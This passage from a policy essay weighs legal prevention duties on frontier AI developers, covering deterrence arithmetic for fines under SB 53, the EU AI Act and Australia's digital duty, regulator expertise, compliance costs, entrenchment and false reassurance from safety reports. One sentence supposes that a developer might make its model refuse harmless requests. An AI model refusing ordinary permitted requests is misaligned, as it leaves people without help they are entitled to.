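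Because of competition, safety costs AI developers more than fair recruitment costs most employers. An employer that advertises jobs more widely may well find better staff, while a developer that delays a model may lose customers to a rival. OpenAI has said that it doesn't believe the industry has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". A company that believes this but keeps racing its competitors needs a rule that binds them too. National duties can bind only companies that sell in that country.

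The regulator may also lack the skill to judge a safety plan, as American meat inspectors did. The judges in *Bridges* didn't need to understand facial recognition in detail to see that the police had never tested it for bias, and a specialist laboratory later did the testing. Generalist officials could likewise ask developers specific questions and pay outside experts to check the answers. This would work for known dangers, such as AI helping people hack, but someone would still need to know enough to ask about new ones.

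### Whether the fines are large enough

The hypothetical developer, with $30 billion in assets and $10 billion in annual turnover, will skip its $200 million safety programme unless it expects to lose more than $125 million as a result. Without the threat of liability, that threshold rises to $200 million. The table shows how often a regulator would have to catch such a breach and fine it at the maximum rate to deter it.

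| Law | Largest fine for this developer | Breaches it must fine if liability also applies | Breaches it must fine without liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Impossible with one violation | Impossible with one violation |
| EU AI Act | $300 million | More than 42% | More than 67% |
| Australia's digital duty | $500 million | More than 25% | More than 40% |

A regulator of every workplace in a country could not realistically reach these rates, but one that examines every frontier developer could. Regulators seldom impose the maximum fine, though. If the EU fined the developer half the maximum, it would have to catch more than 83% of breaches even with liability in force. The Australian figure also depends on the duty covering the precaution, which is doubtful for catastrophic risks.

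Fines look even weaker when the precaution is to delay a release. Suppose the developer loses a tenth of its turnover, or $1 billion, for each year its new model is late. A delay of more than about 110 days would cost it more than the largest EU fine, even if it were certain to be fined. If a regulator can keep the model off the market until the developer has done the required work, the developer gains nothing by skipping that work.

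Basing fines on turnover also favours young companies. A start-up with $1 billion in turnover and $20 billion from investors could face a maximum EU fine of only $30 million, even if its model were as dangerous as a larger rival's. Basing fines on computing costs, as SB 1047 would have done, would reduce this problem.

### Cost, entrenchment and false reassurance

Cost is the most common objection to prevention duties. The Australian government expects its online safety changes to cost Australian businesses an average of A$1.4 million a year (Office of Impact Analysis, *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety*, 2026). This figure greatly understates the total because it leaves out the foreign companies that run the largest platforms. It also consists mainly of spending on staff, lawyers and compliance systems, not sales lost by making products safer.

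The same document warns that services may become more cautious than the government intends, for example by moderating content too strictly. An AI developer could make its model refuse harmless requests. These are good reasons to spare small, low-risk businesses, but weaker reasons to spare frontier developers, which are few and whose precautions can be worth far more to society than they cost. Regulators should still have to show why they expect a requirement to work, as platforms were asked to do in the Australian draft, because an expensive precaution that does nothing would be a waste at any company.

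A second worry is that duties protect large companies from competition. If complying costs $20 million a year, that is 0.2% of turnover for a company with $10 billion but 20% for one with $100 million. Legislators usually respond by exempting smaller developers or less powerful models, and the Australian draft let the minister exempt services that pose little risk or have few users. Exemptions help, but those based on company size work badly if a small company can build a dangerous model, which becomes easier as training gets cheaper. Basing the exemption on what a model can do would be safer, although somebody would have to test the model first.

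Large companies can also benefit by shaping what counts as compliance, as American employers did with grievance procedures. A regulator can limit this by setting its own tests and letting newcomers use them for free. By contrast, David Brat, the US ambassador to Australia, objected that the digital duty would burden American companies more than their competitors. This would be fair if non-American rivals were exempt, but the draft defined the duty by the service a company provides, not by its nationality.

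Critics also argue that a duty can create false reassurance. Newsom said this about SB 1047, and the Nimrod's safety case did falsely reassure people. One reply is that without a duty, people would have to rely on the developer's publicity, which is hardly more trustworthy. But a bad report to a regulator can do more damage than a misleading advertisement, because it is likely to reassure judges, customers and the developer's own staff more.

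A better reply is to make such reports harder to misread. The law could require developers to state which dangers they didn't test for and what their tests might have missed, and to pay outsiders to look for mistakes in the report's argument. Courts could treat the report as evidence, but never as grounds for immunity. Some reports would still give false reassurance, because outsiders can overlook the same danger as the developer.
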